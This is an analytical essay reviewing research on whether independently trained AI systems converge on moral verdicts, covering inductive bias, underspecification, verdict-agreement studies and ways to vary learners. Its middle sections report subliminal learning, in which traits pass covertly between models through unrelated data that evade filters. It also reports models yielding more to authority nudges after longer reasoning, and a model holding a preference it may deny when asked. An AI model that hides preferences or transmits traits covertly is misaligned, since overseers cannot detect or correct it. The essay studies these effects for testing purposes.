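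Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave networks random weights and examined the functions they computed. They measured each function's complexity by how rapidly its output changes as the input changes, how high the powers are in a polynomial that matches it, and how well a standard algorithm can compress its outputs. The three measures mostly agreed. With the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, almost every random network computed a simple function.

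Other designs behaved differently. The table shows how the parts of a network affected the complexity of its functions.

| Effect on complexity | Parts of the network |
|---|---|
| Lower | ReLU and similar activation functions, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), layer normalization (which keeps activations on a standard scale) |
| None | Width |
| Higher | Other activation functions such as sine, large weights, depth, multiplying activations by one another |

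Not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference between slowly and rapidly changing functions. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new data. They suspect that popular network components became popular partly because their bias suits real data.

In a transformer, attention raises complexity by multiplying activations together, while residual connections and layer normalization lower it. When Teney and colleagues generated text from untrained copies of GPT-2, the sequences were fairly simple on average, and changing the activation function made them simpler or more complex. Reflectors built from similar parts may therefore share a bias that was present before training.

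The bias also carries over to trained networks. In one experiment, the correct answer depended on the remainder after dividing a sum by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the answer flip more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved only the version with 10. On the other two, they fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three once the researchers adjusted the scale of their activations.

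Another experiment is closer to the problem with moral verdicts. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and during training both the digit and the colour predicted the correct answer. The researchers then randomized one of the two to see which the network had been using. Networks strongly biased toward simple functions relied on the colour. Those biased toward moderately complex functions did best at reading the digit, which was the intended task.

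Moral examples can have the same structure. Suppose a network learns from cases of killing animals, and in nearly all of them the animal both suffers and loses the rest of its life. Either fact is then enough to predict that people will object. An animal that lives well and dies painlessly loses the rest of its life but doesn't suffer, so a network's answer to the question about such animals will depend on which fact it has learned to use. If one fact is easier for all deep networks to learn, ten reflectors could agree for that reason.

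### Training without an optimizer

Random networks aren't fitted to any data, so they can't show by themselves what an optimizer adds. A better test compares networks trained by gradient descent with random networks that happen to fit the same training data. According to Teney and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues found in 2023 that methods without gradients produce networks that predict new data well about as often as gradient descent does. Teney and colleagues could reproduce this result with a different loss function but not with their unbiased architecture, which is good evidence that the architecture was responsible.

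Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the comparison in more detail in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell even numbers from odd ones, then recorded each network's answers on 100 new digits. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers. They ran stochastic gradient descent a million times with different starting weights and counted how often each set appeared. They then estimated how often each set would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training data. Drawing enough networks would have taken too long, so they used a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

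The two methods gave very similar results. The same few tens of sets of answers accounted for 90% of the probability in both. The average error was 1.88% with gradient descent and 1.61% with random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and with several optimizers. They conclude that the optimizer has only a secondary effect on which function a network learns.

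Most of the digits were easy, so a few tens out of 10³⁰ is a less narrow choice than it sounds. If every network gets the same 95 digits right and only five are ambiguous, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of answers. The new digits also came from the same collection as the training digits, so the experiment shows how alike networks are on familiar material, where most of them are also correct.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) explain mathematically why random networks that fit the data can predict well. They consider drawing a large network's weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data, and suppose that a much smaller network could also explain the data. The large network can imitate the small one in a vast number of ways. For example, if the weights leading out of its spare neurons are close to zero, the other weights of those neurons barely matter. These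 imitations take up so much of the space of possible weights that a random draw will probably land on one of them, or on a network that predicts about as well.

If the large network has width W and depth D, the small one has width w and depth d, and there are n training examples, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about

w × d × W × D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. For illustration, a network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons has over 9 million weights. If 3 layers of 10 neurons could explain the data, the top of the fraction is only 300,000. A similar guarantee holds when an adversary has corrupted some of the labels.

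This evidence suggests that the architecture is the main source of simplicity bias, at least on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Madhow and Wang assume that new inputs come from that distribution, and Mingard and colleagues tested only inputs that do, so we can't tell from either result whether the optimizer's effect remains secondary off-distribution.

### When the same recipe gives different answers

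The three-point problem from the beginning shows why this matters. Gradient descent from zero fitted a cubic curve through the points and predicted 2.14 at x = 3. Suppose that each learner instead draws its four starting weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gradient descent then ends at the curve

y = (5x + 3x² − x³)/7 + (z/√14) × x(x − 1)(x − 2)

where z is a random number from the same distribution. Drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the points would give exactly the same range of curves, so in this small problem the match that Mingard and colleagues found is perfect.

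| Input | Average prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1.5 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| x = 3 | 2.14 | 1.60 |
| x = 10 | −92.9 | 192 |

At x = 10, learners that all start from zero agree perfectly, while the outputs of learners with random starts are scattered over hundreds of units, even though all the learners have the same architecture, data and optimizer. Testing them only at x = 1.5 would wrongly suggest that the starting weights hardly matter.

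Real networks can behave like this too. In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and used the same training data, but differed in random details of the later training. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

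In a study from the same year, D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. A training method is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They found examples in medical imaging, language processing and other fields.

Copies of one model can differ this widely on a question about grammar. That is evidence against the strongest version of the shared-bias explanation, on which all deep networks reach the same answer whenever the data leave a question open. It also makes agreement among ten different reflectors on a hard moral question more surprising than their common architecture might suggest.

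But the copies of BERT also shared a bias. Even the best one got a third of the swapped sentences wrong, and some got all of them wrong, because the copies tended to classify a sentence as following from another if it contained the same words. Random differences in training affected how strongly each copy relied on this shortcut. A tester who looked only at the spread of scores could miss that the errors all went in the same direction.

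### Scientific models far from their training data

The most direct evidence on how agreement changes outside the training data comes from chemistry and biology. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models that encode molecules, materials or proteins. The models' representations of small molecules were clearly similar, even though some models take the positions of atoms as input and others take chemical formulas written as text. Models that predicted energies more accurately also tended to have representations closer to those of the most accurate model.

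The researchers then compared familiar and unfamiliar input for the models that work with atoms. Most of these models had learned from inorganic materials, so a collection of materials served as the familiar input and a collection of large molecules as the unfamiliar input.

On the familiar materials, the accurate models resembled one another, and the weak ones differed from them and from each other. Training data mattered more than architecture here, since models with different architectures but the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture but different data.

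The pattern reversed on the unfamiliar molecules. Almost all the models predicted poorly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information and now grouped by architecture. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had fallen back on a common, incomplete representation that lacked important chemical information.

Whether the models agreed more on the unfamiliar molecules or on the familiar materials depends on the measure. Scores that cover the whole arrangement of inputs were higher for the molecules, but scores based on close neighbours were lower. In image and language models, by contrast, close neighbours provided the most reliable evidence of convergence.

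As with vision transformers, training sometimes reproduced a bias that other models get from their architecture. Some models have a built-in rule that rotating a molecule must not change its energy. The Orb V3 models lack this built-in rule, but the versions trained with a penalty for breaking it ended up with representations close to those of models that have it.

The researchers could tell the models' shared representation was inadequate because chemists can calculate a molecule's energy and compare it with a model's prediction. But if ten reflectors all fell back on the same incomplete understanding of an unfamiliar moral problem, a tester would see ten matching answers and no errors.

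### What this implies for unfamiliar moral questions

It isn't obvious which moral questions are unfamiliar to a system trained on most of what people have published. A question is unfamiliar if the training data don't separate the considerations that it separates, even if they cover its topic at length. People have written a great deal about farm animals, for example, but far less about painless killing than about cruelty, and less still about whether it would be wrong to delete one of a thousand identical conscious programs.

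On such questions, a bias towards slowly changing functions would tend to make a network give the same verdict on cases it represents as similar. That may favour extending a familiar judgment to new cases over drawing a sharp line, such as one between humans and other animals. This is a guess, since the experiments on simplicity used small networks and artificial tasks, and a function that is simple for a network may not match a simple moral theory.

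Long reflection could make a small bias matter much more. As a reflector reasons, it builds on its own earlier text and may move further and further from anything people have written. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of reasoning supports one side of a question, the final verdict goes with the majority of steps, and a shared bias gives every step a 55% chance of supporting "wrong". With one step, at least nine of ten reflectors would give the same verdict only about 3% of the time. With 101 steps this rises to about 52%, and with 401 steps to about 98%.

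Counting steps doesn't settle real arguments, because one good objection can overturn a hundred weak points. The calculation is also the same if the 55% comes from a slight ability to recognize moral truth. So a weak influence of either kind could produce near-unanimity after long reflection, and near-unanimity does not show that the reasons for the verdict were strong.

The chemistry results suggest a test. If reflectors agree on familiar moral questions because of their training data, their answers to those questions should group by training data. If an architectural bias takes over on less familiar questions, the answers should begin to group by architecture. Reflectors that were tracking the truth would not be expected to split in either way. The test needs reflectors with different architectures, because a bias shared by all transformers would make them agree instead of separating them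 into groups.

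## Checking whether moral verdicts agree, and what else could explain it

To check whether reflectors' answers group by architecture or by training data, testers need the moral verdicts themselves, because similar representations don't guarantee similar verdicts. Several groups have measured models' moral verdicts and found a lot of agreement, though mostly before the models did any reflecting. Shared training text, shared training goals and copying between models could all produce this agreement without a shared inductive bias.

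### From representing a question to answering it

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families. They gave the models 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded the activations in every layer as each model finished reading a problem. Their main averages cover the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

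Usama and Chang split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier, using only the activations, could first predict better than chance whether the model would solve the problem. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but turn those encodings into answers differently.

These are raw CKA scores without null calibration. The models' encodings contain more numbers than there are problems, so chance could account for much of the 0.875. The drop to 0.274 is harder to explain by chance, because both scores come from the same models and the same problems. But Usama and Chang also report an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

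The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The two groups contain about 200 problems each, so chance should inflate both scores by similar amounts. The pattern reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, whereas there are many good ways to answer a question about science or everyday life. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it still needs a separate test. The chemistry models also shared a fallback on molecules they handled poorly, so high similarity on a difficult question may reflect a shared way of failing.

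Untrained models, whose weights were still random, were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. They also shared more nearest neighbours, with a score of 0.592 against 0.435. Chance is a poor explanation for those neighbour scores, because two networks that each picked five neighbours at random from 799 other problems would share less than 1% of them on average. So the untrained models had a lot in common before they had learned anything about the world. Some of that similarity probably comes from the architecture and some from the prompts, since even a random network may place two similarly worded prompts close together.

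Information that models share may also have little effect on what they answer. A classifier trained to predict one model's successes from its activations predicted another model's successes with 66% accuracy, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information from the activations changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers.

None of the 800 problems is about ethics, so the study provides no direct evidence about moral agreement, but it is fairly good evidence that a tester can't infer agreement from similar representations. Pairs of models that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906), although these scores were computed from varying numbers of problems, which affects raw CKA.

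### Agreement before reflection

The leading models that Machidon and colleagues tested, which agreed with one another about 91% of the time, did so more often than the human annotators, who agreed about 88% of the time. To allow for lucky matches, Machidon and colleagues also calculated Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.815 for the models and 0.755 for the people.

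Each annotator has some unusual opinions, while a model that has learned from millions of people may tend to give the typical answer. This would make models agree with one another more than individual people do, and it is a simpler explanation for their greater agreement than moral insight. The same three models matched the majority of the annotators in 88% to 89% of cases, which fits this explanation.

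In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found more variety by asking for ratings. He gave 21 models from six developers 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and asked them to rate how wrong each act was from 0 to 4. The descriptions came from a survey of Americans based on moral foundations theory in psychology, which divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

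Models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings, and OpenAI's models formed an especially clear group. As a developer's models became larger and more capable, their ratings generally moved further from the American average, with more weight on care, fairness and liberty and less on loyalty and authority. Most of the models answered without reasoning first, so the ratings are largely initial views. A few, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-Mini, reason before answering.

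In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues seem to have found the opposite trend, with more capable models being more alike. They repeatedly asked each model to choose between two outcomes, then gave each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the differences between the numbers predicted the model's choices. The cosine similarity between two models' lists of utilities rose substantially with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Most models also fell close together on a map of political views that covered 150 proposals for US policy.

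Both trends can be real, because cosine similarity measures direction, not distance. Suppose we score models on two moral concerns, relative to the average person. Two developers' older models score (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their newer models score (4, 1.5) and (4, −1.5). The distance between the developers has grown from 2 to 3, but the cosine similarity has risen from 0 to about 0.75, because both have moved a long way in the same direction on the first concern.

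If ethics has correct answers and capable models reason better, truth-tracking would make their values more alike. But capable models are also better at learning whatever their training data contain. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data cause the convergence they found, but they did not test this. Some of the values they measured are also hard to see as moral discoveries. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly. A reflector would presumably reject that exchange rate, which is a good reason to measure verdicts after reflection too.

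### Does reflection bring models closer together?

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) with and without reasoning before they answered. Each model gave yes-or-no verdicts on 100 scenarios, three times in each mode, and Madur used the majority verdict.

The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

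| Scenarios | Instant answers | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| The 79 on which all five instant answers agreed | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| The 21 on which they did not | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Reasoning made almost no difference overall. On the disputed scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, but the increase is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. On four of the 79 undisputed scenarios, reasoning led one model to disagree with the others.

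The way Madur selected the disputed scenarios could also create a rise like this. Suppose every model has an 80% chance of answering "wrong" to every question, whether or not it reasons. The questions on which the five models disagreed the first time will average about 5.2 agreeing pairs out of ten. When the models answer those questions again, the average will be 6.8, even though the models haven't changed. Real models are steadier than this. In Madur's data, repeated answers in the same mode differed on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios, so selection probably explains only part of the rise. A second round of instant answers to the same 21 scenarios would show how much.

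The models also reasoned very little by the standards of the test we are considering. Claude averaged 33 tokens (word fragments) per answer, roughly a long sentence, while Qwen averaged 2,639. Claude changed 1% of its verdicts and Qwen changed 9%, but Gemini also changed only 1% with 532 tokens, so length doesn't fully explain the difference. All five models changed the ethical theory they named as the basis for a verdict more often than the verdict itself.

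Most of the agreement in this study therefore existed before the models reasoned, as we would expect if it came from shared data or post-training. Many of the scenarios are well-known examples from moral philosophy, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. Madur points out that the models were almost certainly trained on text about these cases and may have memorized the usual answer. The models disagreed mostly on scenarios that philosophers also dispute, such as torturing someone to find a bomb.

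### Noise, hints and discussion

Two models can't agree with each other very reliably if each one's own verdicts are inconsistent. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) asked models, including versions of GPT, Mistral and Llama, to apply one ethical theory to scenarios that differed only slightly, and found significant inconsistency. Madur found much steadier verdicts when only the wording changed. Each model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine of ten reworded pairs. The difference may be because small changes to the facts disrupt verdicts more than rewording does, or because newer models are more consistent.

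A tester can correct for this noise. If each model has a settled answer to every yes-or-no question and gives it 90% of the time, two models with the same settled answer will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and two with opposite settled answers will agree 18% of the time. If the observed agreement is 75%, their settled answers must match on about 89% of the questions, because 0.89 × 82% + 0.11 × 18% is about 75%. The tester can find out how often each model gives its settled answer by asking it the same question several times. Without this correction, the tester could mistake greater consistency for moral convergence, because models whose answers become less random as they reflect will agree more often even if their settled answers stay the same.

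Reflection can also make a model more responsive to hints. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested whether models change their moral answers when a supposed authority favours a different one. GPT-4o gave in to harmful nudges about 10% of the time when it answered directly, 32% when it first wrote one or two sentences of reasoning, and 56% when it could reason at length. GPT-4o is an old model, and models trained to reason may resist better. But if an experiment's instructions hint at the expected conclusion, long reflection could lead every model to it.

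On moral questions, the nine models in that study were about as easy to move towards the benchmark's answer as away from it. On factual questions, they changed their answers more readily when the suggested answer was correct. So a tester can't assume that models which resist bad advice about facts will also resist it about ethics.

Discussion between models is another source of agreement. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models gave verdicts on dilemmas and then debated those they disagreed on. In the first round, GPT found the person describing the dilemma not at fault in 79% to 85% of cases, compared with 51% to 56% for Claude and Gemini. The pairs still agreed immediately on most dilemmas, but they needed more rounds for some and did not agree on others within the limit. The final count therefore includes both agreements that existed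 before any debate and agreements reached after one model changed its verdict.

Discussion can also move a whole group in one direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared six models' solitary ratings of dilemmas with their ratings in groups of two or three. The researchers told the groups to work towards a shared judgment, and the groups were more willing than the solitary models to accept breaking a moral rule for the greater good. If ten reflectors took part in such a discussion and all became more utilitarian, the discussion would be enough to explain the change. To test the effect of reflection alone, a tester has to keep the reflectors apart until each has given its final answer.

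### What overlapping data and tasks do to networks

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared data causes representational similarity by training pairs of networks from scratch and controlling what each pair had in common. The networks were small and included image classifiers, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories. They trained ten pairs for each image experiment and six for each text experiment, with different random seeds.

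Li and colleagues changed the share of training examples that both networks saw, from none to all, while keeping the task, the architecture and the amount of data the same. CKA generally rose as the overlap increased, both on inputs like the training data and on inputs unlike it. The image-compressing network was a partial exception, which they attribute to its small size.

To vary only the task, they made images that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour, and gave both networks the same images at every level of overlap. At the lowest level, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned to name two attributes, with one in common. At the highest level, both learned to name all three. CKA rose with the overlap here too.

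In the remaining experiments, data and task overlap increased together. For example, two language models might share one, two or all three of the text collections they learned from. CKA usually rose as overlap increased, but it decreased for familiar images on two of the image datasets.

Li and colleagues summarized the results with mutual information, which is the average of the pointwise mutual information in the argument for the Platonic hypothesis. It is 0 if knowing the overlap does not help predict how similar two networks are, and the more it helps, the higher the value.

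| What varied | What stayed fixed | Mutual information with CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training examples in common | Task, architecture, amount of data | 0.360 |
| Attributes that both networks had to name | Images, architecture | 0.566 |
| Share of classes or text collections in common | Architecture | 0.747 |

These numbers measure how closely similarity follows overlap, not how much overlap raises similarity. They also don't show that tasks matter more than data, because the figure for tasks alone comes from a different dataset and a single type of network, and the highest possible value depends on how many levels of overlap an experiment has. The safer conclusion is that both kinds of overlap make networks more alike. Chance is unlikely to explain the trend, because the two networks in each pair had the same architecture at every level of overlap.

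Because every pair shared an architecture, the experiments also can't show how much inductive bias contributes compared with data or tasks.

Even networks with the lowest level of data overlap are not fully independent. Two networks trained on different halves of Shakespeare have no passages in common, but both learn Shakespeare's vocabulary, metre and attitudes. Similarly, two developers could make sure that their training sets share no documents and still train on the writing of the same culture. Li and colleagues note that several well-known language models even learned from the same sources, such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. To make the reflectors' data independent, a tester would need texts that express different moral traditions, because removing duplicate documents would not be enough.

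### Shared objectives and post-training

The training objective, which defines success during training, is another possible cause. An inductive bias, by contrast, selects among solutions that meet the objective equally well. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025), Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 image networks on 23 sets of images. Some were trained to assign images to labelled categories, some to match images with captions, and some on images alone.

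Researchers tested whether two networks that are relatively similar on one set of images are also relatively similar on another. The correlation between pairs' similarities on different image sets averaged 0.756, so the ranking of pairs mostly carried over. Consistency depended more on the training objective than on architecture or size. It was highest for networks that learned from images alone and lowest for those that learned categories. Networks that learned to match images with captions had the most similar representations.

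The effects of the objective and the data are hard to separate in this study, because only the networks that learned from captions were trained on the largest datasets. If the objective does matter more than architecture, a tester who replaces a transformer with another design but still trains it to predict the next word may have changed the less important factor. All of today's leading language models were first trained to predict the next word. The study included no language models, so it is uncertain how far this applies to them.

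In post-training, nearly all developers also aim for a helpful assistant that tells the truth and avoids cruelty and prejudice, even though their methods differ. Claude's training involves a written constitution and human feedback, for example, while DeepSeek's relies more on rewards for answers that a program can check. Because the intended behaviour is similar, the training tasks still overlap, in the terms of Li and colleagues' experiments.

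The ratings of disloyalty that Kirgis collected may be an example. On average, models judged it less harshly than people did. He suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, as when an employee must choose between protecting the company and telling the truth, and that developers deliberately train models to be honest. If so, ten reflectors could all conclude that honesty outweighs loyalty because each one's developer wanted an honest product. Kirgis did not test this, and his data can't show when in training the attitude appeared.

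Looking inside models before and after post-training gives a better idea of the stage. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven pairs of models, each a pretrained model and its post-trained version. For each of five moral foundations, they averaged a model's activations on about 200 scenarios and subtracted its average activations on contrasting scenarios. The difference is a direction in the model's activations that represents the foundation, such as care. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about care lay further along the care direction than other posts.

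All seven pretrained models separated all five foundations, so these categories don't depend on post-training. But in the weakest cases, the direction ranked a relevant post above an irrelevant one only a little more than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also built the directions from scenarios already sorted by moral foundations theory, so a model might pass the test just by recognizing topics.

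Post-training then changed the models in different ways. It made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral-7B, but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. The directions also affected the models' answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the foundation's direction to the activations increased the weight the model gave that foundation, and subtracting it decreased that weight.

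Yu and colleagues studied each model's internal structure and did not measure how closely the models' verdicts matched, but their findings fit with Kirgis's. Pretraining on human text could give models similar moral categories, and each developer's post-training could then change how much those categories count. That would make verdicts group by developer, even among models with nearly identical architectures, as Kirgis found. A bias shared by all deep networks can't explain differences between developers, although it may still explain some of what their models have in common.

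### Values that pass from model to model

Much of the text that models learn from now comes from other models. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), developers generate large amounts of training text with models, refine models on their own outputs, and train pretrained models on answers from post-trained ones. Text collected from the web also contains more and more AI writing. A model trained on another model's answers to moral questions will probably pick up the views in them. A tester could find this copying by reading the training data.

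Some copying leaves no visible trace. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data unrelated to that trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes how the researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, have it write sequences of numbers, and then train a "student" model on those numbers. The student comes to prefer owls too. In the original demonstrations, the teacher and the student were copies of the same model.

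A short calculation shows why a common starting point could matter. Let w₀ be the weights that both models start with, and suppose that giving the teacher its preference changed its weights to w₀ + Δ. If the change is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about JΔ, where J is the table of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student starts at w₀ and takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step changes its weights by

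ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The inner product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So if the step has any component along Δ, it is towards the teacher's weights, whatever the training examples are about. This doesn't guarantee that the student will come to like owls, but it makes some transfer of the teacher's other traits plausible. If the student starts from different weights, the step it takes has no such relation to Δ.

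The effect can last through repeated rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for owls and had it generate number sequences. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those sequences, had that copy generate new ones, and continued for ten generations. They filtered out everything except digits and punctuation. The tenth generation still preferred owls in all three lineages.

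Ordinary sentences can transmit traits too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* reports that students picked up a teacher's preference from its paraphrases of unrelated text, and even from paraphrases of text that contradicted the preference. Searching for keywords and checking that the paraphrases were faithful revealed nothing. The trait a student acquires may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that students often became more likely to choose colours related to the teacher's favourite.

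None of these experiments involved moral views, and a preference for owls is much simpler than a position on animal farming. But they matter to a tester because two of the ten reflectors may descend from the same pretrained model. One could then have acquired a moral leaning from training data the other wrote, even if those data contain no moral claims. This seems less likely between reflectors from unrelated pretrained models, though they can still copy opinions stated openly in the text. A tester therefore needs to know which pretrained model each reflector came from and which models wrote its training data, since reading the data may not reveal the connection.

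## Varying the learners

If reflectors agree only because of something they share, they should agree less once a tester removes it. A tester can vary seven main things, and varying each one can rule out some explanations of the agreement but not others.

| What the tester varies | Causes of agreement this can remove | Causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Preferences of one design, such as the transformer | Training method, text, developers' values |
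| Training method | Preferences of gradient descent or next-word prediction | Architecture, text, developers' values |
| Regularization | The effect of one penalty, such as weight decay | The learner's other preferences |
| Initialization | Accidents of one random start, or descent from one pretrained model | Preferences that hold for nearly every start |
| Training text (corpus) | Opinions and arguments common in one collection | The learner's own preferences, and whatever all human writing shares |
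| Post-training values | Values that developers rewarded | Everything from pretraining |
| Reflection procedure | Effects of one prompt, one order of arguments or one time limit | Everything from training |

### Architecture

In a transformer, attention lets each word draw information directly from every earlier word. A recurrent network processes one word at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier words. State-space models are a newer type of model, related to recurrent networks, that train quickly on large amounts of text.

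*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 550 billion weights that relies mostly on state-space layers and performs about as well as other leading open models on tests of reasoning. It is strong enough to serve as a reflector, but it is a hybrid that still uses some attention. NVIDIA replaced most of the attention in this family to make the models faster. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano has 52 layers, of which 23 are state-space layers, 6 are attention layers, and 23 process each word separately. If a bias comes from attention, six layers may be enough to preserve it.

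RWKV-7 is fully recurrent, and its largest version has at least 14 billion weights, but it is well behind the leading systems. It may also differ from a transformer less than it appears to. *Cross-attention for State-based model RWKV-7* (2025) shows that the way it updates its running summary of the text approximates linear attention, a simplified form of what transformers do.

Diffusion language models look like a bigger change, because they start from a text with some or all of the words hidden and fill in many of them at once, in any order. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) made the largest example here, the 100-billion-weight model in *LLaDA2.0*, by converting an ordinary next-word model. They designed the conversion to keep what the original had learned, including its "representational geometry", but a tester would want to change what the conversion kept.

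Other conversions change even less. In *BYOD*, Kuiper and Bagheri (2026) froze every weight of four existing models and added new parts that make up 4.1% to 5.8% of each converted model. Each conversion took about three to four hours on one graphics processor. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) mainly changes the network by letting attention also reach later words. A converted model can help check whether writing from left to right affects a verdict, but a tester shouldn't count it as a new learner.

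Diffusion models trained from scratch would be a better test, but Bie and colleagues report that these mostly have 8 billion weights or fewer and still lag behind the best next-word models. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) provides the cleanest comparison, between a diffusion model and a next-word model with about a billion weights each, trained with the same architecture, text and other settings. This isolates the effect of the training objective, but models of this size are too weak to reflect on values.

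### Training method

Evolution strategies are the most developed alternative to gradient descent. The method makes many copies of a network, adds a small random change to the weights of each, and scores the copies. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well:

w_new = w_old + α × average of (fᵢ × Eᵢ)

Here Eᵢ is the random direction of change for copy i, fᵢ is that copy's score, and α is the step size. The procedure doesn't calculate a gradient, so it seems to avoid the inductive biases of gradient descent.

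When the random changes are small, evolution strategies still follow the gradient on average. Suppose copy i has weights w_old + σEᵢ, where Eᵢ is a random direction and σ is small. Its score is roughly f + σ(g · Eᵢ), where f is the original score and g is the gradient of the score. When we multiply by Eᵢ and average over many copies, the f term disappears because the random directions cancel out. The remaining term averages to σg, so the step points along the gradient. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves a rigorous version of this for very large networks, as long as σ shrinks fast enough as the number of weights grows. Evolution strategies and gradient descent differ when the random changes are larger, so a tester who wants a different bias would need to use larger changes.

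Sarkar and colleagues also pretrained a small recurrent network this way, without gradients, to predict text one character at a time. It did slightly better than a small transformer trained by gradient descent on batches of the same size. But training it took about a million copies of the network per step and 180 times as many hours of computation as the transformer, and it is far too weak to discuss ethics. They had more practical success with fine-tuning, which improved a version of RWKV-7 with 14 billion weights from 13% to 30% on a mathematics competition. However, that model had been pretrained with gradient descent, so it could already have had any moral leaning that gradient descent produces.

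Learners that aren't neural networks, such as decision trees and programs that count word sequences, would be the most different of all, but none of them can write a reasoned moral argument. They could still learn the simpler task of predicting people's verdicts. A tester could describe 500 moral cases by features such as pain, consent and lost years of life, fit a decision tree and a neural network to people's verdicts on them, and compare the two models' predictions for unusual combinations of features. If the predictions differ, the choice of learner matters for those cases.

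### Regularization and initialization

The random seed and the penalty are easy to vary in small networks. Varying either in a large network means repeating all of pretraining, and developers rarely release capable models that differ only in one of them. The five GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared are much too weak to use as reflectors.

Testers can vary the seed and the penalty more easily during post-training than during pretraining. NVIDIA has released the pretrained version of Nemotron 3 Ultra along with training data and recipes, so a well-funded tester could post-train several copies. The BERT copies that differed so much on swapped sentences show that random details at this stage can matter. But all the Nemotron copies would start from the same pretrained weights.

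### Training text

Some of the most useful new models for this purpose are trained only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion word fragments of English published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. talkie-lm's download page, *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons.

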